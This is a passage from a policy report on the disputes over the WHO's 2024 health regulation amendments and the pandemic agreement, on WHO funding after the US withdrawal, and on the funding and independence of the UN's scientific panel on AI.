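The complaint about hurried review is also partly right. Article 55 of the Regulations requires the Director-General to send states the text of any proposed amendment at least four months before the Assembly considers it. Governments had the original proposals well over a year in advance. But WHO (2024) records that the Bureau's text stayed open for written comments until 6 May, less than four weeks before the vote. According to The Washington Stand (2024), delegates were still negotiating when the Assembly ran into overtime, and they adopted the amendments late on 1 June.

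Whether this broke Article 55 depends on what "proposed amendment" means. The WHO easily complied if it means the proposals negotiators worked from, but not if it means the final text states decided on. Hardly any negotiation could meet the second standard, since the final compromise always comes late. The four months are meant to give governments time to study what they are about to adopt, and here they had little. But they had more than a year after adoption to reject the amendments, which weakens the claim that the WHO rushed anyone into a binding commitment.

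Some duties are vague, and the one that matters most to American critics is the new duty to build a capacity for addressing misinformation. The Regulations do not define misinformation or require governments to remove anything from the internet. A government could meet the duty by answering rumours with accurate information, but one that wanted to silence its critics could cite the duty as justification. Kennedy and Rubio warned that the wording might stifle "valuable scientific debate". They had reason to fear censorship by governments, but much less reason to fear it from the WHO, which gained no power to censor.

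The last objection is that even non-binding advice can put pressure on a government. Kennedy and Rubio complained of "undue influence" on American health policy. A poor country that relies on the WHO for technical help may find the WHO's advice hard to refuse, and opposition parties anywhere can ask why a minister ignored it. The Review Committee objected to a proposal because of this kind of pressure. Under the proposal, states should accept or refuse WHO help within 48 hours and explain any refusal, and the WHO would share their reasons with other states. The committee thought this might undermine sovereignty, although states could still have refused help.

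COVID-19 suggests that the pressure is weak, at least on powerful states. At the end of January 2020 the WHO declared an emergency and advised against travel restrictions. The United States restricted travel from China the next day, many other governments followed, and the WHO could do nothing about it.

### The rejections of July 2025

The United States sent its rejection one day before the deadline. Its withdrawal from the WHO had not yet taken effect, and without the rejection the amendments would have applied to it from September.

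Besides citing lockdowns and censorship, Kennedy and Rubio said that the amendments expanded the WHO's role in emergencies and in "equitable access" to medical products, that the public had too little say in drafting them, and that they did nothing about the WHO's susceptibility to political influence, above all from China. They also objected that the vague wording might make responses focus on "political issues like solidarity" rather than speed.

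Some of this is correct. The amendments do give the Secretariat more work on medical supplies, and they do not try to insulate it from powerful members. But the last complaint is hard to reconcile with the others. China influenced the WHO in January 2020 mainly by controlling access to information, and the WHO would need more authority over governments, not less, to better resist one that withholds data.

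Rejecting the amendments also did little to free the United States from the WHO's advice, because the older Regulations, which also provide for emergencies and recommendations, still applied to it. The United States did avoid the new "pandemic emergency" label, the additional duties to cooperate, and the broader list of capacities to maintain.

Italy's health minister wrote to Tedros on the same day to refuse the changes, according to 9Colonne's *WHO, USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* reports that Israel also rejected them. Both countries had abstained on the pandemic agreement two months earlier.

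### Why eleven states abstained

No state voted against the pandemic agreement in May 2025. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the eleven that abstained: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Not all of them were defending sovereignty against the WHO.

The People's Health Movement attributes the positions of Russia and Italy to worries about sovereignty. Poland wanted to complete a domestic review first, which is similar to the complaint about parliamentary consent. Egypt objected to what it saw as opaque conduct by other parties before the decision. Bulgaria, Iran and Paraguay were unhappy that the system for sharing pathogens and vaccines was unfinished.

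Iran's complaint was nearly the opposite of the American one. Its delegate regretted the "lack of binding commitments" on access to medical products and the transfer of technology, and that the agreement did not mention the effect of sanctions on health systems. Two other abstainers, Jamaica and the Netherlands, had been closely involved in the agreement. Jamaica told the Assembly, on behalf of 22 countries in the Americas, that the region was ready to finish the work. A Dutch official, Roland Driece, had co-chaired the negotiations until 2024.

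The United States took no part in the vote. Kennedy told the Assembly by video that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction" of the WHO's pandemic response.

### Sovereignty over pathogens

Many developing countries see a threat to their sovereignty in handing over pathogen samples and genetic sequences while companies elsewhere make the vaccines and sell them to richer buyers. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, states have sovereign rights over the genetic resources in their territory. Many of these governments claim the same rights over pathogens and expect something in return for access. In May 2025, South Africa's health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, speaking for the African region, said his country had shared pathogens "often without equitable returns".

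The dispute already appeared in the 2022 proposals. One would have required a state to give the WHO samples from a reported outbreak within a fixed number of hours. Another would have ruled out any requirement under the Regulations to share sequence data until a working system for sharing benefits existed. The Review Committee supported both the exchange of samples and fair access to the products, but did not think one had to be conditional on the other, and the countries that feared giving up their samples for nothing disagreed.

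The Bureau's draft of April 2024 did not satisfy them either. Gopakumar, writing for Third World Network at the time, argued that the draft recognised equity as a principle but lacked effective means to achieve it, and left states to find the money. Negotiators then put the exchange of pathogens for vaccines into the pandemic agreement, but the details of that exchange remain unsettled.

More than 80 states submitted draft contracts for manufacturers in December 2025, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). When the Assembly extended the talks in May 2026, it expressly told negotiators to work on legally binding contracts between users and the WHO. The European Union has since proposed a rival to the African group's federated model. Both models include such contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data and when a company's obligations should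 begin. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that the WHO would build on in separate negotiations. Developing countries want users to sign when they get access, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan's *WHA79* (2026).

The pathogen complaint calls for stronger international rules, whereas the American one calls for weaker ones. Kennedy and Rubio objected to the WHO's role in equitable access, which many poorer governments found too weak. A compromise that moved towards one side was therefore likely to lose the other's support. The pathogen complaint is also hard to dismiss as misinformation, because the agreement itself includes the principle that access and benefits should go together.

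### Why the United States and Argentina said they were leaving

The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026) said that the United States was freeing itself from the WHO's "constraints". The secretaries blamed the organisation for failures during COVID-19 and accused it of abandoning its core mission and acting against American interests.

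The administration also complained about money. It called the WHO mismanaged and corrupt and said that the United States paid an unfair share compared with China, according to *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization* (Yazdi-Feyzabadi, Haghdoost and colleagues, 2025). The editorial, which strongly opposes the withdrawal, argues that the United States provided about 20% of the WHO's budget, less than its share of about 25% of the world economy. China's voluntary contributions were small, at around $42 million, which supports the case for asking China to pay more but does not show that the United States was paying too much for its size.

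Argentina notified the United Nations of its departure from the WHO on 17 March 2025 and treated it as effective a year later. Its government promised to keep cooperating on health through regional bodies and agreements with individual countries while "fully safeguarding its sovereignty" (Euronews, 2026). Officials under President Javier Milei had said the WHO's advice did not work because it was based on political interests, not science (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). In May 2025 Argentina's health minister, Mario Lugones, and Kennedy issued a joint statement on their countries' withdrawals (HHS, *Joint Statement with Argentina Health Minister*, 2025).

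Argentina may not have had a legal right to leave. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* explains that the WHO's constitution has no exit clause and that only the United States reserved a right to withdraw when it joined. When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, the WHO did not accept their withdrawal and listed them as "inactive". Argentina relies on the general law of treaties, which it reads as allowing a state to leave on reasonable notice if a treaty does not mention withdrawal.

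If Argentina is wrong that it can leave the WHO, the organization's 1946 constitution limits sovereignty more than either of the new texts. Parties to the pandemic agreement will have an explicit right to leave it. In practice the difference is smaller, because the WHO cannot make Argentina attend meetings or follow its advice.

### Did donors' money feed the distrust?

Some critics, such as Morris and colleagues, link the WHO's funding to its authority. People who accept their argument have a reason to distrust even voluntary advice, because they doubt that it is really the WHO's own. Some who do not oppose the WHO also worry about its funding. Yazdi-Feyzabadi and colleagues warn that if private foundations replace American money, decisions about global health could shift towards a small group of wealthy donors.

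Donors feature much less in official statements. When Kennedy and Rubio complained of political influence on the WHO, they singled out China, which gives it relatively little money, and did not mention the Gates Foundation or earmarked grants in that statement. The United States was in a poor position to object to earmarking because it had attached conditions to all of its own voluntary contributions in 2024. Argentina's phrase "political interests" could mean donors, but it could equally mean governments.

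The timing also counts against funding as the main cause. Voluntary contributions had exceeded dues since the early 1990s, and for most of that period the WHO's rules attracted little popular opposition. COVID-19 changed that by bringing health advice into people's daily lives. Donor funding may have made the WHO easier to attack once people were angry. Critics' statements are not enough to show that it increased public distrust, which would require surveys asking people why they distrust the organisation.

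### What the opposition changed

The accusation that the new rules threatened national sovereignty had its clearest effect in Article 22 of the pandemic agreement, which negotiators included in response. The article denies the WHO any power to direct national policy. It takes no power away from the WHO, because nothing else in the agreement grants such a power.

It is less clear how much campaigners contributed to the defeat of the proposal for binding recommendations. Public opposition probably made the proposal harder to defend, but it might well have failed anyway. The Review Committee had advised against it on practical as well as political grounds, and few governments, whatever their politics, want to be bound by the WHO's instructions.

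Berman and Sharma (2024) note in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* that the text became milder again between April and June 2024. For example, the Bureau's draft definition of a pandemic emergency covered an event that was causing, or likely to cause, social, economic or political disruption. The adopted definition gives the Director-General less room to declare an emergency, because it requires "substantial" disruption or a "high risk" of it and no longer counts political disruption.

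Other cuts to the draft made the Regulations less useful. The final text dropped a provision on compliance, and Nina Schwalbe, a health-policy consultant who followed the talks, asked how anyone could now hold countries to account, according to Think Global Health. The final text also dropped a proposed duty for countries to make reasonable efforts to give WHO teams access to outbreak sites. Access would have been subject to national law, and countries could have refused it if they gave reasons. Most of the Review Committee thought the duty workable. Had it been in force in January 2020, it might have put some pressure on China to admit a team sooner.

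The Bureau's proposed "early action alert" was also dropped. It would have let the Director-General issue a warning, with non-binding advice, about an event that fell short of an international emergency. The Bureau calculated that the alert could have been used six times since 2007, including in the week between the two meetings on COVID-19 in January 2020. Some governments had objected to it on operational grounds, so sovereignty may not have been the reason it was dropped. But the decision left the WHO without the intermediate warning that its experts had lacked that week.

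The concessions did not win over the strongest opponents. The American government rejected the adopted amendments even though they contained none of the binding orders it described.

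## What happened when the WHO raised its dues and lost its largest contributor?

The WHO's member states raised their dues by 20% for 2024–25 and by another 20% for 2026–27. But the United States had owed 22% of the total, and its departure left the WHO's dues for 2026–27 slightly below what it billed for 2024–25. The WHO also lost its largest source of voluntary money. It cut its base budget, nearly a quarter of its staff left, and China became the largest payer of dues.

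### The plan to raise dues

After decades of frozen dues, the Executive Board set up a working group on the WHO's finances in January 2021. On its advice, the Assembly agreed in 2022 to raise dues in steps until they supply half of the base budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Dues already supplied 22% of the base budget, so the target requires a smaller increase than the WHO's stated starting point of 16% suggests. The 16% figure measures dues as a share of the whole approved budget.

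The first step raised dues from $957 million to $1,148 million for 2024–25. According to PAHO, the second would have added $230 million over two years if the United States had stayed. Without the United States, the second step brings in about $90 million a year, roughly a sixth of what the country had been contributing, counting its grants in 2024 and a year of its dues.

The Assembly has to approve each increase in dues with the budget, so the 2022 decision did not commit governments to any particular increase. Before the vote in May 2025, the Secretariat acknowledged that it could not assume the second increase would pass.

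### China's objection, and others

In February 2025, the Executive Board discussed the second rise, which China and one other state opposed. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China's delegate called the world's economic recovery "sluggish" and pointed out that China had supported the first rise. Most other speakers supported the second rise, including Senegal on behalf of the 47 African members.

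China had the most money at stake, with its yearly dues set to rise from $87.6 million to $137.8 million. By the WHO's calculations, the reform's 20% rise caused less than half of that increase, $23 million. The other $27 million came from the UN's updated scale, which raised China's share of the dues from 15% to 20% to reflect its larger economy. The same update cut Brazil's share so much that Brazil would pay $1.8 million less than before, even after the 20% rise. President Trump had long complained that China paid too little for its size, and the new scale partly addressed this just as the United States stopped paying.

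Other governments were more concerned about how the WHO spent its money. Board members questioned a 9.5% rise in basic pay for professional and senior staff. Tedros replied that a lower cost-of-living allowance would cancel it out. Several members also wanted clearer figures on staff costs. At the Assembly in May, delegates argued over whether the budget cuts treated the regions fairly and asked for better tracking of spending.

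In the end, no state objected to the second rise in dues. Health Policy Watch reported that Germany's delegate called it the best vaccination against the WHO's "dependency on a very few donors".

### The 2024 fundraising round

The WHO's plan combined higher dues with an "investment round", launched in May 2024 to raise $7.1 billion in voluntary contributions for its base programmes over 2025–28. It wanted more donors, and it wanted them to promise money for four years at a time with fewer conditions.

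The WHO borrowed the investment round from Gavi and the Global Fund, which ask all their donors for several years' money at once and collect pledges at a public event. de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2024), in *WHO's 'Investment Round'*, doubted that it would suit the WHO. Gavi can estimate what a vaccine costs and how many deaths it prevents. The WHO mostly writes guidance and coordinates other people's work, so its effects are much harder to measure. The WHO nevertheless claimed in its appeal to donors that the $7.1 billion it was seeking would save at least 40 million lives and return $35 for every dollar.

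The WHO reached these figures by counting the effects of any policy on which it had issued guidance, whoever paid to carry the policy out. Gavi and the Global Fund therefore also claim to save some of the same 40 million people. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng feared that this kind of appeal would push the WHO towards work with countable results, as earmarking does. They also noted that the WHO would be competing for money with Gavi, the Global Fund and others in the same year, while donor governments were cutting aid.

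The results have been mixed. A pledging event in May 2025 raised another $210 million, including $80 million from Switzerland and $57 million from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. Mongolia and Cambodia joined 42 other first-time contributors, most of them low- or middle-income countries. Core voluntary contributions had also grown before the American exit, reaching $398 million for 2024–25 by March 2025, compared with $238 million at the same point two years earlier.

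But voluntary funding as a whole became less flexible. The share that was most tightly earmarked rose from 87% in 2022–23 to 91% in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*. The round seems to have done more to attract new donors than to get existing donors to loosen their conditions.

### What the American withdrawal cost

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025, a year before it took effect, but the money stopped almost at once. The country ended several grant agreements, which cost the WHO $259 million it had not yet spent. Just under half was for the base budget, and most of the rest was for emergencies. The WHO also stopped expecting the American dues for 2024 and 2025, and lowered its forecast of dues for the two years from $1,148 million to $887 million.

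In March 2025 the WHO's managers were $581 million short of what they needed to pay for their staff and planned work, including $317 million for the salaries of existing staff. Yet the WHO had or expected to get 96% of the money for its approved base budget, which left a gap of $210 million. The two shortfalls differ mainly because donors had earmarked most of the available money, and the WHO had just lost a large part of the dues that would normally have filled such gaps.

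The WHO cut travel, stopped replacing retiring staff and renegotiated contracts. It expected these measures to save $148 million in 2025, less than half of the salary gap. In May 2025, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the World Health Assembly that the gap for 2026–27 would be more than $500 million (UN News, 2025).

The Assembly then adopted a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27. News reports usually call this a 21% cut, measured against the $5.3 billion plan the Secretariat drew up before the withdrawal. *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal* (Ravelo, 2025) points out that the cut was 14% compared with the $4.97 billion budget for 2024–25. Inflation makes the real cut larger. Aid reductions by other donor governments also contributed to the cut.

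The Secretariat proposed leaving the American share out of the budget instead of asking the remaining members to cover it, so the loss fell on the WHO's programmes and staff. To cover the share, each remaining member would have had to pay about 28% more, on top of the 20% rise.

### Who lost their jobs, and where

By 13 March 2026, the WHO had recorded 2,507 staff departures, 1,232 of them because posts were abolished, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The WHO expected its workforce to be nearly a quarter smaller by the middle of the year. It also merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34 and cut its senior leadership from 14 people to seven.

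The cuts to the base budget differed by office. These figures are from the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025).

| Office | 2024–25 | 2026–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | $1,468 million | $1,125 million | –23% |
| Africa | $1,326 million | $1,139 million | –14% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | $618 million | $534 million | –14% |
| South-East Asia | $487 million | $417 million | –14% |
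| Western Pacific | $408 million | $347 million | –15% |
| Europe | $364 million | $309 million | –15% |
| The Americas | $296 million | $255 million | –14% |

Headquarters may have lost less than the table suggests. The new budget has a separate line of $140 million for "global technical centres" that the old one did not have. If headquarters used to pay for these centres, its actual cut was about 14%, similar to the cuts elsewhere in the organization.

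Some of the regional cuts also removed money and posts that existed only on paper. The WHO's budget director, Imre Hollo, told the Assembly that most regions' new budgets were still larger than they were likely to spend. The eastern Mediterranean office planned to go from 2,253 positions to 1,432, according to Ismail in *Programme budget 2026–2027*, but about 30% of the original positions were vacant. The office would still lose well over a hundred filled positions, in a region that includes Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan.

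Governments and researchers disagree about where the WHO should have cut. The Center for Global Development wants a smaller WHO that concentrates on work no country can do alone, such as setting standards and watching for outbreaks. It therefore objects to headquarters taking the largest cut. According to Think Global Health, the poorest countries warned the 2026 Assembly about losing the WHO experts they depend on in their own capitals.

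Flexible money helped limit the effect of the lost funding on the Africa office. The WHO's total flexible funds fell by 6%, but it kept Africa's allocation at $447 million. The office needed more, so it started a campaign to raise $250 million in 250 days, and had raised $137 million by July 2025. Donors included Gavi, the Global Fund and the Gates Foundation, all of which usually earmark what they give.

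### Which programmes are short of money

Some of the WHO's largest shortfalls are in preparing for health emergencies and responding to them. In March 2025 it had only 50% of the money it had budgeted for preparing countries, 58% for detecting and responding to outbreaks, and 44% for protecting people from ruinous medical bills. In February 2026 Tedros again named emergency preparedness as a "pocket of poverty", along with drug-resistant infections and the effects of climate change on health (UN News, 2026).

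These figures measure each programme's total shortfall, not just the part caused by the US withdrawal. Preparedness was already underfunded in 2020–21, during the pandemic. The withdrawal made this shortage worse because it left the WHO with less money from dues to spend on work that donors neglect.

The emergency programme also relies on appeals outside the base budget, and by May 2026 these were $553 million short. The WHO keeps a separate contingency fund to act in the first days of an outbreak, before donors respond. The fund is supposed to hold $100 million but had less than $20 million. Maria Van Kerkhove, who then ran the WHO's department for epidemics and pandemics, called this "dangerously low" during an Ebola outbreak.

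### The gap that remains

By February 2026 the WHO had raised about 85% of the money for its 2026–27 base budget. Tedros told the Executive Board that the organisation would have been "in a far worse situation" without the higher dues, and that the rest would be hard to raise. In May, official reports put the remaining gap at $420 million, or 10%, although Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, still put it at 15% that week. Either way, the gap was much smaller than in May 2025, when the WHO was about $1.7 billion short. But the WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 and took in only $3.1 billion, so it was still drawing on its reserves.

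Members do not always pay their dues, which adds to the WHO's funding trouble. The WHO collected only about 70% of its dues for 2025, with more than $184 million still unpaid. The United States owes about $130 million of this, and dozens of other governments owe the rest.

The United States owes about $280 million for 2024 and 2025. When the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the US first paid what it owed for the current financial year. It has not paid, so the WHO has not accepted its withdrawal. Gian Luca Burci, formerly the WHO's chief lawyer, told Health Policy Watch that "for WHO the US is still a member until it pays". If the US still has not paid by May 2027, the Assembly will suspend its vote. This sanction may work on governments that want to take part, such as Iran, which cleared enough of its debt in 2026 to keep its vote.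 But the US has little reason to care, since it says it has already left and did not attend the 2025 Assembly.

Several people hope to succeed Tedros, and the WHO's finances are an issue in the contest. One candidate, Indonesia's health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, said in November that countries must pay more, but that the WHO should also rethink its spending priorities rather than seek replacement funding, according to CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026).

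### How much has the dues' share really risen?

The WHO's own calculations put dues at about $1.07 billion, or 25% of the new $4.2 billion base budget, against a target of 50%. Health Policy Watch reported in May 2025 that the share would be 40%, which is almost certainly wrong. Forty per cent would be $1.68 billion, more than the WHO would have billed even if the United States had stayed. The figure may refer to all flexible money, which covered 42% of base financing in 2024–25.

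| Budget | Dues | Base budget | Dues' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, before the rises | $957 million | about $4.35 billion | 22% |
| 2024–25, as approved | $1,148 million | $4.97 billion | 23% |
| 2024–25, without American dues | $887 million | $4.97 billion | 18% |
| 2026–27, as first planned, with American dues | $1,378 million | $5.3 billion | 26% |
| 2026–27, as approved, without American dues | $1,075 million | $4.27 billion | 25% |

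The share of the budget funded by dues rose from 23% to 25% between the two approved budgets, but only because the total budget shrank. The dues themselves fell by 6% and would have covered just under 22% of the 2024–25 budget.

Leaving the American dues out of both periods is fairer to the governments that kept paying. Without them, the share of the budget covered by dues rose from 18% to 25%. About half of this rise came from higher dues from the other members and half from the smaller budget, so the budget cut makes the reform look about twice as effective as it was. The same caution would apply if the 40% figure were right, because those dues would have been only 32% of the $5.3 billion that the WHO originally planned to spend.

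The Center for Global Development says that the dues' share has instead fallen to 17%. That figure appears to be the share of all the WHO's revenue in 2025, including money for polio and emergencies, so it isn't comparable with a target for the base budget.

On any of these measures the WHO is a long way from 50%, and the Assembly has two more budgets to get there. If it raised dues by 20% both times and the base budget stayed the same, dues would reach only about 36%. If the United States were still paying, they would reach about 47%. To reach 50% without US dues, the remaining members would have to accept two rises of about 40% each. The WHO could also raise the percentage by cutting its budget again, but that wouldn't give it any more money to spend.

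### China as the largest payer

China's dues of $137.8 million for 2026 are nearly three times those of Japan, the next largest payer. China's share on the official scale is 20%, but it now owes about 26% of the dues the WHO expects to collect, because the WHO did not reassign the American share to other members.

China also promised an additional $500 million over five years, which its vice-premier, Liu Guozhong, announced on the day the Assembly approved the higher dues. China's mission in Geneva later said this included its higher dues, voluntary contributions and support for projects through a Chinese development fund, but it did not say how much of each. The increase in China's dues from 2025 to 2026, repeated for five years, comes to about $250 million. If China counts all of that, about half of its pledge is money it would have owed anyway.

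Nobody outside the WHO and the Chinese government seems to know how much of its pledge China has paid. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *一毛未付？美退出WHO 北京喊捐159億兌現多少竟成謎* (2026) looked for a record in October 2026 and found none. The headline raises the possibility that China has paid nothing, but the missing record does not show this, because the WHO publishes dues and voluntary contributions separately and has no account that matches the pledge. China's voluntary contributions were low in 2025, however, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). China has taken the United States' place at the top of the list of dues, but it has not replaced the American grants.

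### What higher dues can and cannot prevent

China cannot direct its $137.8 million of dues to a favoured disease or country, as it could with a grant. Dues also let the WHO decide how to spread a loss of funding, as it did when it protected Africa's flexible funds. When a donor ends an earmarked grant, the loss falls on whatever that donor was paying for.

Higher dues do much less to protect the WHO from a large member that leaves or refuses to pay, because they make the organization more dependent on a few very large economies. A WHO funded entirely by dues would have lost more when the United States left. American dues and grants together made up about 17% of what members and donors contributed in 2024. Under the scale of assessments, the United States would have owed 22% of a budget made up only of dues.

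The WHO could now lose a bigger share of its dues if China stopped paying than it lost when the United States did. That gives China some influence, even though its dues carry no conditions. China has also nominated the health official Song Li for Director-General. There is no sign so far that China has threatened to withhold its dues, which are only about 4% of the WHO's total income.

In May 2027, the Assembly will decide on the next rise in dues. If it chooses another 20%, China's dues will go up by about $28 million a year, more than France's entire dues for 2026.

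## Who pays for today's international AI bodies, and who controls them?

The main global AI bodies can study, advise and train, but none can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. The UN AI Panel, which assesses the science, relies on borrowed UN staff and voluntary contributions. China has founded an organisation that plans to charge dues, but as of November 2026 its founding agreement still lacked most of the ratifications it needed. Several governments run institutes that test AI systems and cooperate through a network. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a voluntary fund to help poorer countries acquire AI.

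| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | UN members, through existing UN budgets; Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, voluntarily | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The General Assembly; donors can end their own support |
| UN fund for AI capacity (proposed) | Governments, foundations and others willing to give | For the General Assembly to settle | Donors, by not giving |
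| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member states, once they set the dues; approved donors; paying customers | A council of all member states, which elects its own chair | The member states |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Each government, for its own institute | Each government | Each government, for its own institute |

### How the UN AI Panel works

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus that created the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its 40 members write one report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. They review existing research and may not prescribe policy. They present the report at the Global Dialogue. The Panel can also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses.

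Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, taking governments' nominations into account. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026. A government therefore cannot send its own representative, as it can when it has a seat on the WHO's Executive Board. Members serve until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and no country may have more than two. They elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

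The resolution gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources and mandates", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The resolution also encouraged governments and others to make "voluntary contributions that are made public", for example to pay for people from developing countries to travel to meetings. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, whose staff come from his office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

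The "existing resources" come from the UN, which is short of cash. According to a UN transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres began his remarks at the launch of the Panel's first report by welcoming a change in the UN's financial rules that he had sought for almost a decade. The UN would return unspent money to its members only when it had the cash, at least for a trial period. A panel that borrows UN staff has to compete with their other work for their time.

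The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel when it reviews the UN's wider agreement on digital technology, in the session that opens in September 2027. Governments could therefore change or end the Panel's mandate before its first members' terms end in 2029. Donors cannot abolish the Panel, but they can stop paying for whatever the borrowed staff and regular budgets don't cover. Like the WHO, the Panel gets its authority from an assembly of all states and part of its money from a few donors.

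### Is the Panel independent?

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that the Panel could give governments a shared body of evidence, but only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Its first report quickly raised doubts about the Panel's independence.

That report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), named the Panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic organisation built on technology wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised the report for giving no amounts or conditions and for not separating money from help in kind. Readers therefore cannot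 tell whether the four funders gave similar sums or one of them paid for nearly everything, or whether any of them earmarked its contribution.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They do not oppose the Panel in principle, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. But they find it awkward that a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a private fund.

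The WHO sets a higher standard by publishing how much each donor gives. Even the WHO Foundation, whose donors are mostly anonymous, disclosed the size of their gifts. The UN can argue that naming the donors met the resolution's requirement to make contributions public, but without the amounts the public learns little about who might have influence. The UN does not appear to have disclosed more since the critique.

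The UN's stated safeguards answer some of the other complaints. Tucker and colleagues asked whether governments could filter the Panel's conclusions, as they do when they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The UN's FAQ, which predates the critique, says that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. That seems to rule out line-by-line approval, although the FAQ could be clearer that this covers member states as well as UN officials. Tucker and colleagues would still prefer a formal separation between the Panel and Gill's office, which has its own policy aims.

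The FAQ is less convincing on conflicts of interest. The UN requires members, who serve as individuals, to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. But this helps outsiders only if the UN publishes the declarations or explains how it acts on them. Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a database, and the WHO discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

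Some members have jobs that would make such a review useful. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and a research director at Meta. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the Panel's funders. None of these ties shows bias, and a panel that excluded everyone with links to industry or government would know less about how companies and ministries use AI. Still, readers would trust the Panel more easily if it published its members' interests and said when a member must stay out of a discussion.

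Tucker and colleagues also found the report unclear about how the Panel reached its conclusions. The report notes that no member agrees with every point, but it presents a broad consensus without explaining who disagreed about what. It gives more space to the most advanced AI systems and catastrophic risks than to harm from existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. These risks may well deserve the most attention, but the report does not explain how the Panel chose and ranked its subjects. The members also had little time. They first met on 3 March 2026 and had to present their work at the Global Dialogue, which opened on 6 July.

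Another weakness, which has little to do with donors, is the source of the Panel's evidence. The report warns that AI developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet according to Tucker and colleagues it relies heavily on evidence from those developers and people close to them. The Panel reviews existing research and cannot demand unpublished test results, so even with ample unconditional funding it could still depend on companies for information, much as the WHO depended on China in January 2020.

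Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies:

- The Panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements.
- It should publish records of its deliberations and its replies to outside experts.
- It should set out competing views and how strong the evidence is for each.
- The UN and its member states should disclose members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a permanent committee on conflicts of interest.
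- They should pool or ring-fence donors' money and separate the scientific work from the UN's digital office.

The last remedy is the most relevant to funding. If Germany, Japan and Spain paid into one pool, nobody could link a chapter of the report to a particular government's money. A donor could still leave in protest at a chapter it disliked. Its departure would do more damage if it had provided half of the pool rather than a twentieth, which is another reason to publish the amounts.

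### A voluntary fund for poorer countries

The UN advisory body that proposed the Panel also recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", so compulsory contributions were never part of the plan. Guterres submitted the resulting report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), to the General Assembly in July 2025.

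The money would help countries obtain computing power, data in local languages, trained staff and a national plan for AI. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent", where electricity and internet connections may be unreliable, to "AI developers", which train their own advanced models.

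The tiers matter because countries in different tiers can attract different kinds of money. In the bottom two, returns are often too low for private investors, and according to the report, governments there will probably rely on their own revenue, philanthropy or aid. Countries nearer the top can use more private capital. The UN's term "financing" covers loans, guarantees and shares in companies as well as grants, so a fund could announce a large sum and still have little for a country that cannot repay a loan or offer an investor a profit.

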